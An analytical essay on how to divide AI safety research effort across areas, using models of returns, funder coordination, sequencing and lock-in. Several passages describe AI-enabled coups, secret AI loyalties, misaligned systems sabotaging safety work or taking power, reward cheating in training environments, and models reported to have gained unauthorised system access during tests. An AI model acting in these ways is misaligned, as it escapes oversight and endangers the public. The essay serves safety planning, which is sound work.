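Even if we had a reliable returns curve for every area, the right way to divide effort would depend on how much of it the decision-maker controls. A researcher controls one career, an organisation the work of perhaps 25 people, and a funder perhaps a hundred salaries. Nobody controls the field as a whole, which is the sum of all their effort. The argument for concentration can be right for one of these four and wrong for another.

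Suppose a field has 600 researchers and six areas, each aimed at a different route. A researcher who split her time equally among the areas would never become good at any of them, so she picks one. An organisation of 25 that put about four people on each area would lose most of the close criticism that makes small groups productive, so it probably picks one too. If each area ends up with 100 people, the field is balanced even though everyone in it specialises.

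The choice is harder if 100 people are too few for an area to function. Suppose each area needs 150. Then 600 people can staff only four areas, and an even split of 100 per area leaves every area understaffed. In the table, each route has an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, which falls to 2% once its area functions.

| Division of the 600 | Areas that function | Chance of surviving all six routes |
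|---|---|---|
| 100 in each of six areas | 0 | 0.90⁶ = 53% |
| All 600 in one area | 1 | 0.98 × 0.90⁵ = 58% |
| 150 in each of four areas | 4 | 0.98⁴ × 0.90² = 75% |

Increasing returns up to 150 people are a good reason to leave two areas empty, but not five. With 900 researchers, there would be no reason to leave any empty, and the chance of survival would be 89%.

Even with the same returns curve, the best way for a funder to allocate 100 salaries depends on where everyone else works. If two areas already have 120 and 80 people, the funder can bring both to 150 by funding 30 people in the first and 70 in the second. If every area has 60, the funder can bring only one to 150, and should put at least 90 of its salaries there.

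### Small actors and the least protected route

Under a strict weakest-link model, effort should go first to the least protected route, and a small actor may have nothing left for the others. Suppose three routes have protection of 10, 8 and 3, and each unit of effort adds one unit of protection. A donor with 2 units raises the minimum from 3 to 5 by giving both to the third route, but only to 3.67 by splitting them equally. A donor with 12 units should give 1, 3 and 8, which brings every route to 11. Because the balance that matters is across the whole field's effort, a small donor can contribute most to it by funding a single route.

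Increasing returns are also a reason for a small donor to concentrate, but often on an area that already has many people rather than on the least protected route. So a donor who funds only one area could hold either view, and an argument for "focus" that doesn't specify the area leaves out what people disagree about.

The weakest-link advice can go wrong if many donors follow it at once. If ten donors with 2 units each see that the third route is the weakest and all fund it, it rises to 23, and the second route becomes the weakest at 8. Spread across the routes, their 20 units could have brought all three above 13. Donors can avoid this by publishing their plans or deciding one at a time.

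### What it costs to change subject

There is good evidence that individual researchers do better by staying near what they know. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers moved from their earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals cited in a new paper with those its authors had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. This held across fields, career stages and funding contexts.

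Researchers may change subject because their old work was going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. The COVID-19 pandemic helps with this problem because it drew people to a new subject for reasons unrelated to how their work was going. Hill and colleagues found a penalty among them too. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed an earlier version, praised the data but argued that the study explored the benefits of pivoting too little. It also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

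Researchers can also lose by staying put when their field changes. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine-learning researchers through the shift to deep learning. Those who stuck rigidly to their earlier directions kept up their output but were less likely to produce influential work. Large, long-standing teams adapted more slowly. AI safety may be more like machine learning in those years than like an average science, so the average pivot penalty could overstate what its researchers lose by moving.

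*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to draw scientists to a new topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose their own projects but also sets money aside for calls on narrow topics. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) gives opioid abuse therapy and children's brain tumours as examples, with about $2–3 million available per call. To make the 2020 estimate, Myers compared the wording of each call with each scientist's earlier publications and looked at who applied. If scientists pass up a large sum because the topic is somewhat unfamiliar, the size of the sum indicates how costly they find switching topics.

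Scientists are very reluctant to change research topics. Myers found that they were indifferent between a fourfold increase in expected funding and a project one standard deviation closer to their earlier work. The working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the difference at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change, which Myers illustrates with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. He estimates that the team would want about four times the funding to work next on a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV instead of one for dengue, even though both projects would still be vaccine trials in monkeys.

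Money also had much less influence on who applied than similarity did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity to a funding call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimates that scientists would expect roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides, to change their research by 30%.

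These figures may not carry over to AI safety. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost over $100,000. Someone who moves from interpretability to testing models for deception can keep her computer and much of her code. His other reasons, specialised knowledge and personal preference, apply to both fields. A move from interpretability to the law of military command would probably be far harder than anything in his example. Redirection may also be worth its high price. Myers found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

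### Where newcomers should go

Changing subject takes time and effort, which gives researchers a reason to stay in their current subject, whether that is interpretability or biosecurity. How much it takes depends on how different the two subjects are, not on which has more people. It therefore tends to preserve the present division of the field, whether or not that division is good.

Newcomers have less expertise to lose than established researchers, so guiding their choice of area is the least wasteful way to change how the field is divided. At the 21% yearly growth estimated for technical safety staff, a field of 600 gains 126 people in a year. If they all joined one area of 100, it would more than double without anyone changing subject. Evidence that experienced people work best in their own subject can't show that newcomers should join an area that is already large, which the case for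 concentration requires.

Newcomers aren't completely free to choose any area, though. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that even PhD applicants face an admissions penalty if they want to change discipline. Those who got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional success. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline reduced the admissions penalty by roughly three quarters, although the evidence is only suggestive. An area with a few dozen people has few who can write such letters, so large areas have a recruiting advantage unrelated to how much their work reduces risk.

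### Kitcher's chemists

If every researcher picks the area that looks best to her, the field may divide its effort badly. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990), a philosophy of science paper, illustrates this with chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so every chemist uses them. If the structure could have been found only by building models, they never find it, though each made a reasonable choice.

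In the simpler version of the model, n people using method i succeed with probability

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. Returns diminish from the first person. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities. With N chemists, the sum is largest when the number using method 1 is

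n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k),

or when everyone uses method 1, if the formula gives more than N.

If p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.05, a community of 100 should put 57 people on X-rays and 43 on models, which gives it an 83% chance of success. The chance is 60% if all 100 use X-rays. But a community of ten should all use X-rays, because the formula then gives 11.9 people for X-rays, more than the community has. Concentration can therefore be right here without increasing returns, as it can with routes of unequal risk.

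Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A chemist now has a reason to leave a crowded method, since her chance is the method's chance divided by the number of people using it. With the same figures, the chemists stop switching when 72 use one method and 28 use the other. The community's chance of success is then 81%, and the division is close to the best one even though nobody planned it.

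The philosopher Michael Strevens later made a related argument about the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. Making the same discovery a second time adds little for society. If it also earns little credit, scientists have a reason to avoid projects that will probably finish second.

Muldoon and Weisberg, in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, object that both models idealise too much, because the scientists in them know how many people work on each project and how its chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg find that the results aren't robust to changes in these assumptions. Kitcher had anticipated part of this objection and replied that real scientists have a rough sense of when a method has too many people or too few. That may be true of two methods in one department. In AI safety,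 people disagree about the total number of researchers, so an individual probably can't judge whether an area is too crowded.

Credit can also draw people towards the largest area. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, point out that Kitcher's chemists all agree on what counts as an important problem and a good solution. Where groups of researchers have different standards, a prize is worth more in a bigger group because more people care about the problem. Members of a group still compete with each other, but they all gain when the group grows. De Langhe and Greiff compare this to computer operating systems, where developers write software for the system that already has the most users. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits a field where a good interpretability paper has hundreds of potential readers and a good plan for preventing a coup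 has a few dozen.

The biggest difference from AI safety is that Kitcher's two methods are substitutes, while separate routes may all need to be closed. Suppose two routes both had to be closed, and the same two formulas gave the chances of closing each, independently of the other. The chance of closing both is the product p₁(n)·p₂(N − n), which is largest at an even split whatever p₁ and p₂ are. In this strict case, a route that is harder to close should get as many people as an easier one, whereas a less promising method should get fewer than a better one. Kitcher treats the division of effort between fields as a separate problem and leaves it open, noting that the difficulty of retraining may get in the way.

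### Funders who decide separately

Kitcher's selfish chemists divide themselves well because the first person to leave the crowd does well by it. Under increasing returns, she may not. In a second version of the model, a method needs a critical mass of people:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(3u² − 2u³), where u = n/m,

up to m people, after which the chance stays at pᵢ. Suppose m is 30, p₁ and p₂ are as before, and all 100 chemists use X-rays. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. One who left to build models alone would have a 0.1% chance, so nobody leaves, although moving 30 people would raise the community's chance from 60% to 90%. Seven people who left together would have 0.59% each, still slightly too little. Eight would have 0.66% each, and others would then have a reason to follow. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move several people at once may make science more flexible.

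Funders can get stuck in the same way. Suppose two funders have 10 units of effort each, and neither area A nor area B produces anything until it has 18. The table gives the total effort in each area for each pair of choices.

| | Funder 2: all to A | Funder 2: half to each | Funder 2: all to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder 1: all to A | 20 and 0: A works | 15 and 5: neither works | 10 and 10: neither works |
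| Funder 1: half to each | 15 and 5: neither works | 10 and 10: neither works | 5 and 15: neither works |
| Funder 1: all to B | 10 and 10: neither works | 5 and 15: neither works | 0 and 20: B works |

Seven of the nine combinations achieve nothing. If both funders start by splitting their money, neither can improve the result alone, because 15 units are still too few. They might conclude from the lack of progress that neither area responds to funding. One remedy is a conditional pledge, in which Funder 1 promises 10 units to area A if others promise at least 8, and keeps its money if they don't.

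The funders may still disagree about which area to build up. Suppose funder 1 values a working area A at 3 and a working area B at 2, while funder 2 values them the other way round. Each would rather pay for the other's favourite than end up with neither, but each may hold out, hoping the other gives in first.

If each area needed only 10 units, joining the other funder would be a mistake. Both areas would work if the funders backed different ones, but if both chose A, B would get nothing. So a funder has to know roughly how much an area needs before it can tell whether another funder's presence is a reason to join or stay away.

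This complicates the fifth premise of the argument for concentration, that other actors won't supply what is missing anyway. What others supply can depend on who moves first. One donor's money makes an area less attractive to the next donor when returns diminish, but more attractive when they increase. With increasing returns, a funder may therefore be right that nobody else will enter an empty area unprompted, but wrong that it would have to pay for everything itself.

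Public agencies sometimes make the first move deliberately. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that how scientists divide their work depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. An AI company has more direct control, since it can move thirty employees to a new team in a week and pay for their retraining.

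But bringing people together once may not keep an area above its critical mass. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of funding because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Those who won funding published more, and on subjects closer to the call for proposals, but both effects faded after four to five years. He knew of no grant that simply paid scientists to change the focus of their laboratory. A funder who wants an area to last should probably spend more on people who haven't yet chosen a subject, since they have no earlier work to go back to.

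## Working on one route at a time

A community that can't staff every research area at once may be able to staff them one after another. Most people would work on one route until its area is useful and then move to the next, so concentration would be a temporary policy.

### Taking turns

Suppose a funder can spend 10 units of effort a year on two areas, and each area becomes useful once it has received 6 units. If the funder works on one area at a time, the first becomes useful after 0.6 years and the second after 1.2. If the funder gives each area 5 units a year, both become useful after 1.2 years. Working on one at a time brings one area forward by about seven months without delaying the other. If dangerous systems arrive in one year, only this approach will have made an area useful by then.

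The answer changes if neither area can absorb more than 5 units a year, perhaps because too few people can train newcomers. A funder who supports one area at a time must then leave half the budget unspent. The first area is ready after 1.2 years and the second after 2.4, whereas both are still ready after 1.2 years if they are funded at the same time.

If each area can use at most 6 units a year, a mixture of concentrating and splitting effort may be best. The first area gets 6 of the 10 units available each year and is ready after 1 year. The second gets the other 4, rising to 6 once the first is ready, and is ready after 1.33 years. If the second area got nothing until the first was ready, it would be ready after 2 years.

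Limits are rarely this sharp. Extra people usually help, though perhaps not in proportion to their number. Suppose an area's yearly progress is proportional to x^λ, where x is its effort per year. Suppose also that 5 units of effort a year make the area useful in 1.2 years.

| λ | Yearly progress when effort doubles | Taking turns: areas ready after | In parallel: areas ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
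| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 0.42 and 0.85 years | 1.2 and 1.2 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 0.60 and 1.20 years | 1.2 and 1.2 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.85 and 1.70 years | 1.2 and 1.2 years |

When λ is above 1, working on one area at a time makes both areas ready sooner, so increasing returns are a strong argument for it. When λ is below 1, the first area is ready sooner but the second is ready later. The case for working on one area at a time therefore depends largely on whether adding people can speed up research.

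Some work is hard to speed up by adding people. Researchers can't design an experiment that depends on an earlier result until they have it, and doubling the number of people drafting a law doesn't halve the time a parliament takes to pass it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a bottleneck in checking *training environments*, the practice tasks that models learn from. By spring 2026 the company was producing these faster than it could check them for flaws, such as ways to earn a reward by cheating, so more people writing environments would only have added to the backlog. Its software could flag a suspicious environment, but a person had to decide what to do about it. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month while it rebuilt the process.

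The example also assumes that a finished area needs no further work and that people can change subject instantly. If the first area needs 2 units a year to remain useful, and the people who move need two months to learn the new subject, the second area is ready after about 1.5 years instead of 1.2.

### Alignment first

A popular plan is to work on alignment first, because aligned AI systems could then do much of the remaining safety work. They might design better screening for DNA orders or search other systems for planted loyalties. Misaligned systems might sabotage this work. If aligned systems made research ten times as fast, the second area in the original example would take 0.06 years instead of 0.6, and both would be ready after 0.66 years.

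A narrower version of this idea appears in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how an AI company should divide its computing power. Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top human experts. One reason might be that such a system, if people still controlled it, could help align its successors, a possibility Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But a system that helps with alignment may be much less help in preventing misuse or a coup.

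Someone could even use an aligned system to stage a coup. Tom Davidson and colleagues, in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), consider systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to stage a coup with such systems, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

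Davidson and colleagues identify three new risk factors for coups. Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, so they would need fewer people who might refuse an order. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. And a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities that make a coup possible. Alignment research could make the first risk worse and might help with the second, but it does nothing about who has access.

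A problem with the alignment-first plan is that systems good enough to take over most safety research would probably also be good enough to help with a coup. In Gan's model, the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, which is roughly when the threat that Davidson and colleagues describe begins. Someone planning a coup might control the first such systems and could choose not to have them work on preventing coups.

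A coup attempt could also let a misaligned system take power, because the plotters would have to give their AI systems a lot of power and couldn't easily have other people supervise them. Preventing coups may reduce the risk from misalignment as well, which is a reason not to leave it until last.

People could also lose control without a coup. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors described *gradual disempowerment*, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer depend on them. Aligned systems might not prevent this, since a company could use a perfectly obedient system to replace its staff. The process may be slow enough that work on it can wait a few years, but each year of adoption could make it harder to reverse, because people who want to reverse it would have less influence.

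Help from AI systems may come too late, or cover too little, to make up for the neglect of other routes. The automated researchers' success in fixing bad behaviour in small models is encouraging, but Anthropic lists several limits to that study. The bad behaviours were narrower than those in its commercial models. The researchers rejected a method only if it damaged one of a few abilities chosen beforehand, so an accepted method could have damaged others. They also didn't test whether the improvements would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

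However, AI may be able to help with other routes before people have solved alignment. Today's systems can already help where people can easily check the results, as those agents did with jailbreaks. The case for solving alignment first is stronger for work that people can't check, because they would have to trust the system that did it.

### When early safety work is worth more

Gan's model gives another reason to do safety work early. It covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts. At first, the company uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. The *hazard* is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI if they haven't already, and it is never zero. Half of the total hazard comes from having capable models in use, and half from training stronger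 ones.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). If a share s of computing power goes to safety, S grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)].

At a 5% share the bracket equals 1, so a year of research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies every later hazard by about 0.36. The same figure appears in Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Knowledge reduces the hazard only in the months after it is gained, so research in the first month reduces it for the longest time and research in the last month has almost no effect.

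Under the formula, safety research is also hard to speed up. When it gets a 5% share of computing power, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. To learn twice as fast, the company would need to dedicate nine times as much computing power, or 45% of the total. Early work is valuable here even without increasing returns, because its results last.

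The table compares several ways of increasing the safety share. Each increase reduces the services customers receive during the 18 months by 11.5%, without slowing the development of more capable models.

| Share of computing power for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% after one switch | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

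Of the 24-point fall from 75% to 51%, about 17 points come from a larger safety share and 7 from using it early. A single switch, made when capability has covered 30% of the distance to its endpoint, captures most of the benefit from timing. By Gan's formulas, progress is slow at first, so capability reaches that point at about month 12, and the second half of the distance takes only the last three months but carries three-quarters of the hazard. "Early" therefore means before models become very capable, which can be most of the total time.

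The probabilities are assumptions. Gan takes the 75% from an AI Futures Project example, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that probability to 40%. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the best schedule lowers the risk to 14%. In an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. If safety research were a quarter as productive as assumed and the underlying dangers were the same, the probability would start at about 98%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower it only to about 97%.

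The main version of the model also assumes that old safety knowledge works just as well on stronger systems. When Gan assumes instead that early knowledge loses half its protective effect by the end, the same constant share leaves a 77% risk rather than 58%. If knowledge goes out of date quickly, that is a reason to do more of the work later.

The model supports doing safety work early. But it includes only one catastrophe, loss of control, and only one kind of safety research, so it can't show whether alignment should come before work on misuse or coups.

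Its central idea can still help with that choice. Suppose a team spends the first year on one route and the second year on the other. Suppose also that a year's work on a route multiplies all later hazard on that route by 0.36. Without this work, the hazards would add up to the following amounts.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Misuse | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

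A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Starting with misalignment leaves a total hazard of 0.452, or a 36% chance of catastrophe. Starting with misuse leaves 0.388, or 32%, even though misalignment is the larger danger overall. By year 3 the team has worked on both routes, so the order affects only the hazard in year 2. If work is equally effective on both routes, the team should start with the one that would be more dangerous in year 2 if no one had worked on it yet.

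### Choices that are hard to undo

A funder who supports one area at a time has to be able to leave the first one. *Lock-in* means staying with an early choice because past investment makes it hard to leave, even when another choice would now be better. The standard model is in Arthur's (1989) *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, where people choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them.

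The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose people join a young field one at a time, in random order, and choose between approaches A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each approach becomes more attractive as more people use it. Those who prefer A have the stronger preference and will choose B only once it leads by seven people, while those who prefer B will choose A once it leads by three. The field would therefore be better off with A.

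Each newcomer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one until A leads by three or B leads by seven, after which everyone joins the leader. The chance that B wins is 3/(3 + 7), or 30%, and the contest takes only 21 newcomers on average. Every newcomer here chooses rationally, but as Arthur notes in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the overall outcome can still be inefficient.

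Correcting the outcome gets harder with time. When B leads by eight people, a small grant would persuade a newcomer who prefers A to choose A. When B leads by 57, the grant would have to be worth as much to her as 50 extra colleagues. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change the path, and that people's expectations can make lock-in worse. If newcomers expect B to win, some will join it before it has much of a lead.

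Under diminishing returns, an approach becomes less attractive as it gets crowded, so a large lead for one approach sends newcomers to the other. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows mathematically that the long-run pattern then doesn't depend on where the process started.

Increasing returns therefore make it more important to choose the right area at the start, which is the fourth premise of the argument for concentration. They increase the benefit of a good early choice and make a bad one harder to reverse. Both effects are stronger when returns are steeper. If each colleague mattered twice as much, a lead about half as large would be enough to lock the field into an area.

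Nuclear power is a well-known example. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, asks why most power reactors use light (ordinary) water, although light-water designs have a reputation for being inferior. He attributes this mainly to the US Navy, which adopted and developed the design early for its submarines. Light water therefore had a large head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was well established by the time other designs were ready.

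The Navy may have chosen a good reactor for submarines, and the problem arose when power companies adopted the same design. AI safety could repeat this if researchers chose a method because it suited today's language models and then kept it for very different systems. But the reactor example shows a problem only if another design would have been better after as much development, which nobody can observe. A method may also become dominant because it is good.

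Unlike Arthur's newcomers, who each decide alone, a funder or company can move many people at once, as Anthropic did in 2026. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

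This shows that a company can redirect a large group within months if one authority makes the decision. Anthropic doesn't report how much the paused features were worth or how productive the engineers were in their new roles. Fortune (2026) describes a move to security work, but Anthropic's statement doesn't give a breakdown of the 150 across security, reliability and privacy.

The move was also easier than leaving a research area for good. Engineers who build products can use many of the same skills to make them secure, and these engineers knew they could go back. Charitable funders have less control than a company, since they can stop paying for one area but can't order its researchers into another.

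Anthropic's effort succeeded in one area but also left a gap in a neighbouring one. The company says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests because someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in this.

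### When to open a second area

The people in charge of a concentrated programme should decide in advance what would make them open a second area. After several years they will have colleagues, software and reputations tied to the first one, and will find it easy to argue for one more year. Any of these conditions would be a good reason:

1. The first area can't use more effort well. For example, recruits are waiting for mentors, or finished experiments are waiting for someone to check them.
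2. The first area has met its target. In alignment, this might be that auditors find 80% of the goals that other researchers have hidden in test models.
3. Work on the second route can't wait any longer. If a defence takes three years to build and the danger may arrive in four, work has to start within a year, even if the first area is unfinished.
4. The first area looks like a mistake. For example, a much simpler method may do the same job, as happened with sparse autoencoders.

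Under the first condition, the programme should send new effort elsewhere, while under the fourth it may need to move people who are already in the first area. In every case, it needs enough effort to make the second area useful. Under the third condition, it may have to take people from the first area before that area is ready.

A small reserve makes these decisions easier. In the original example, if 1 of the 10 units a year were kept back, the first area would take 0.67 years instead of 0.6, or about three and a half weeks longer. A few people could use that reserve to test the favoured approach against rivals and find out what the second area needs. They could also start work that extra staff can't speed up later, such as persuading a government to require screening of DNA orders.
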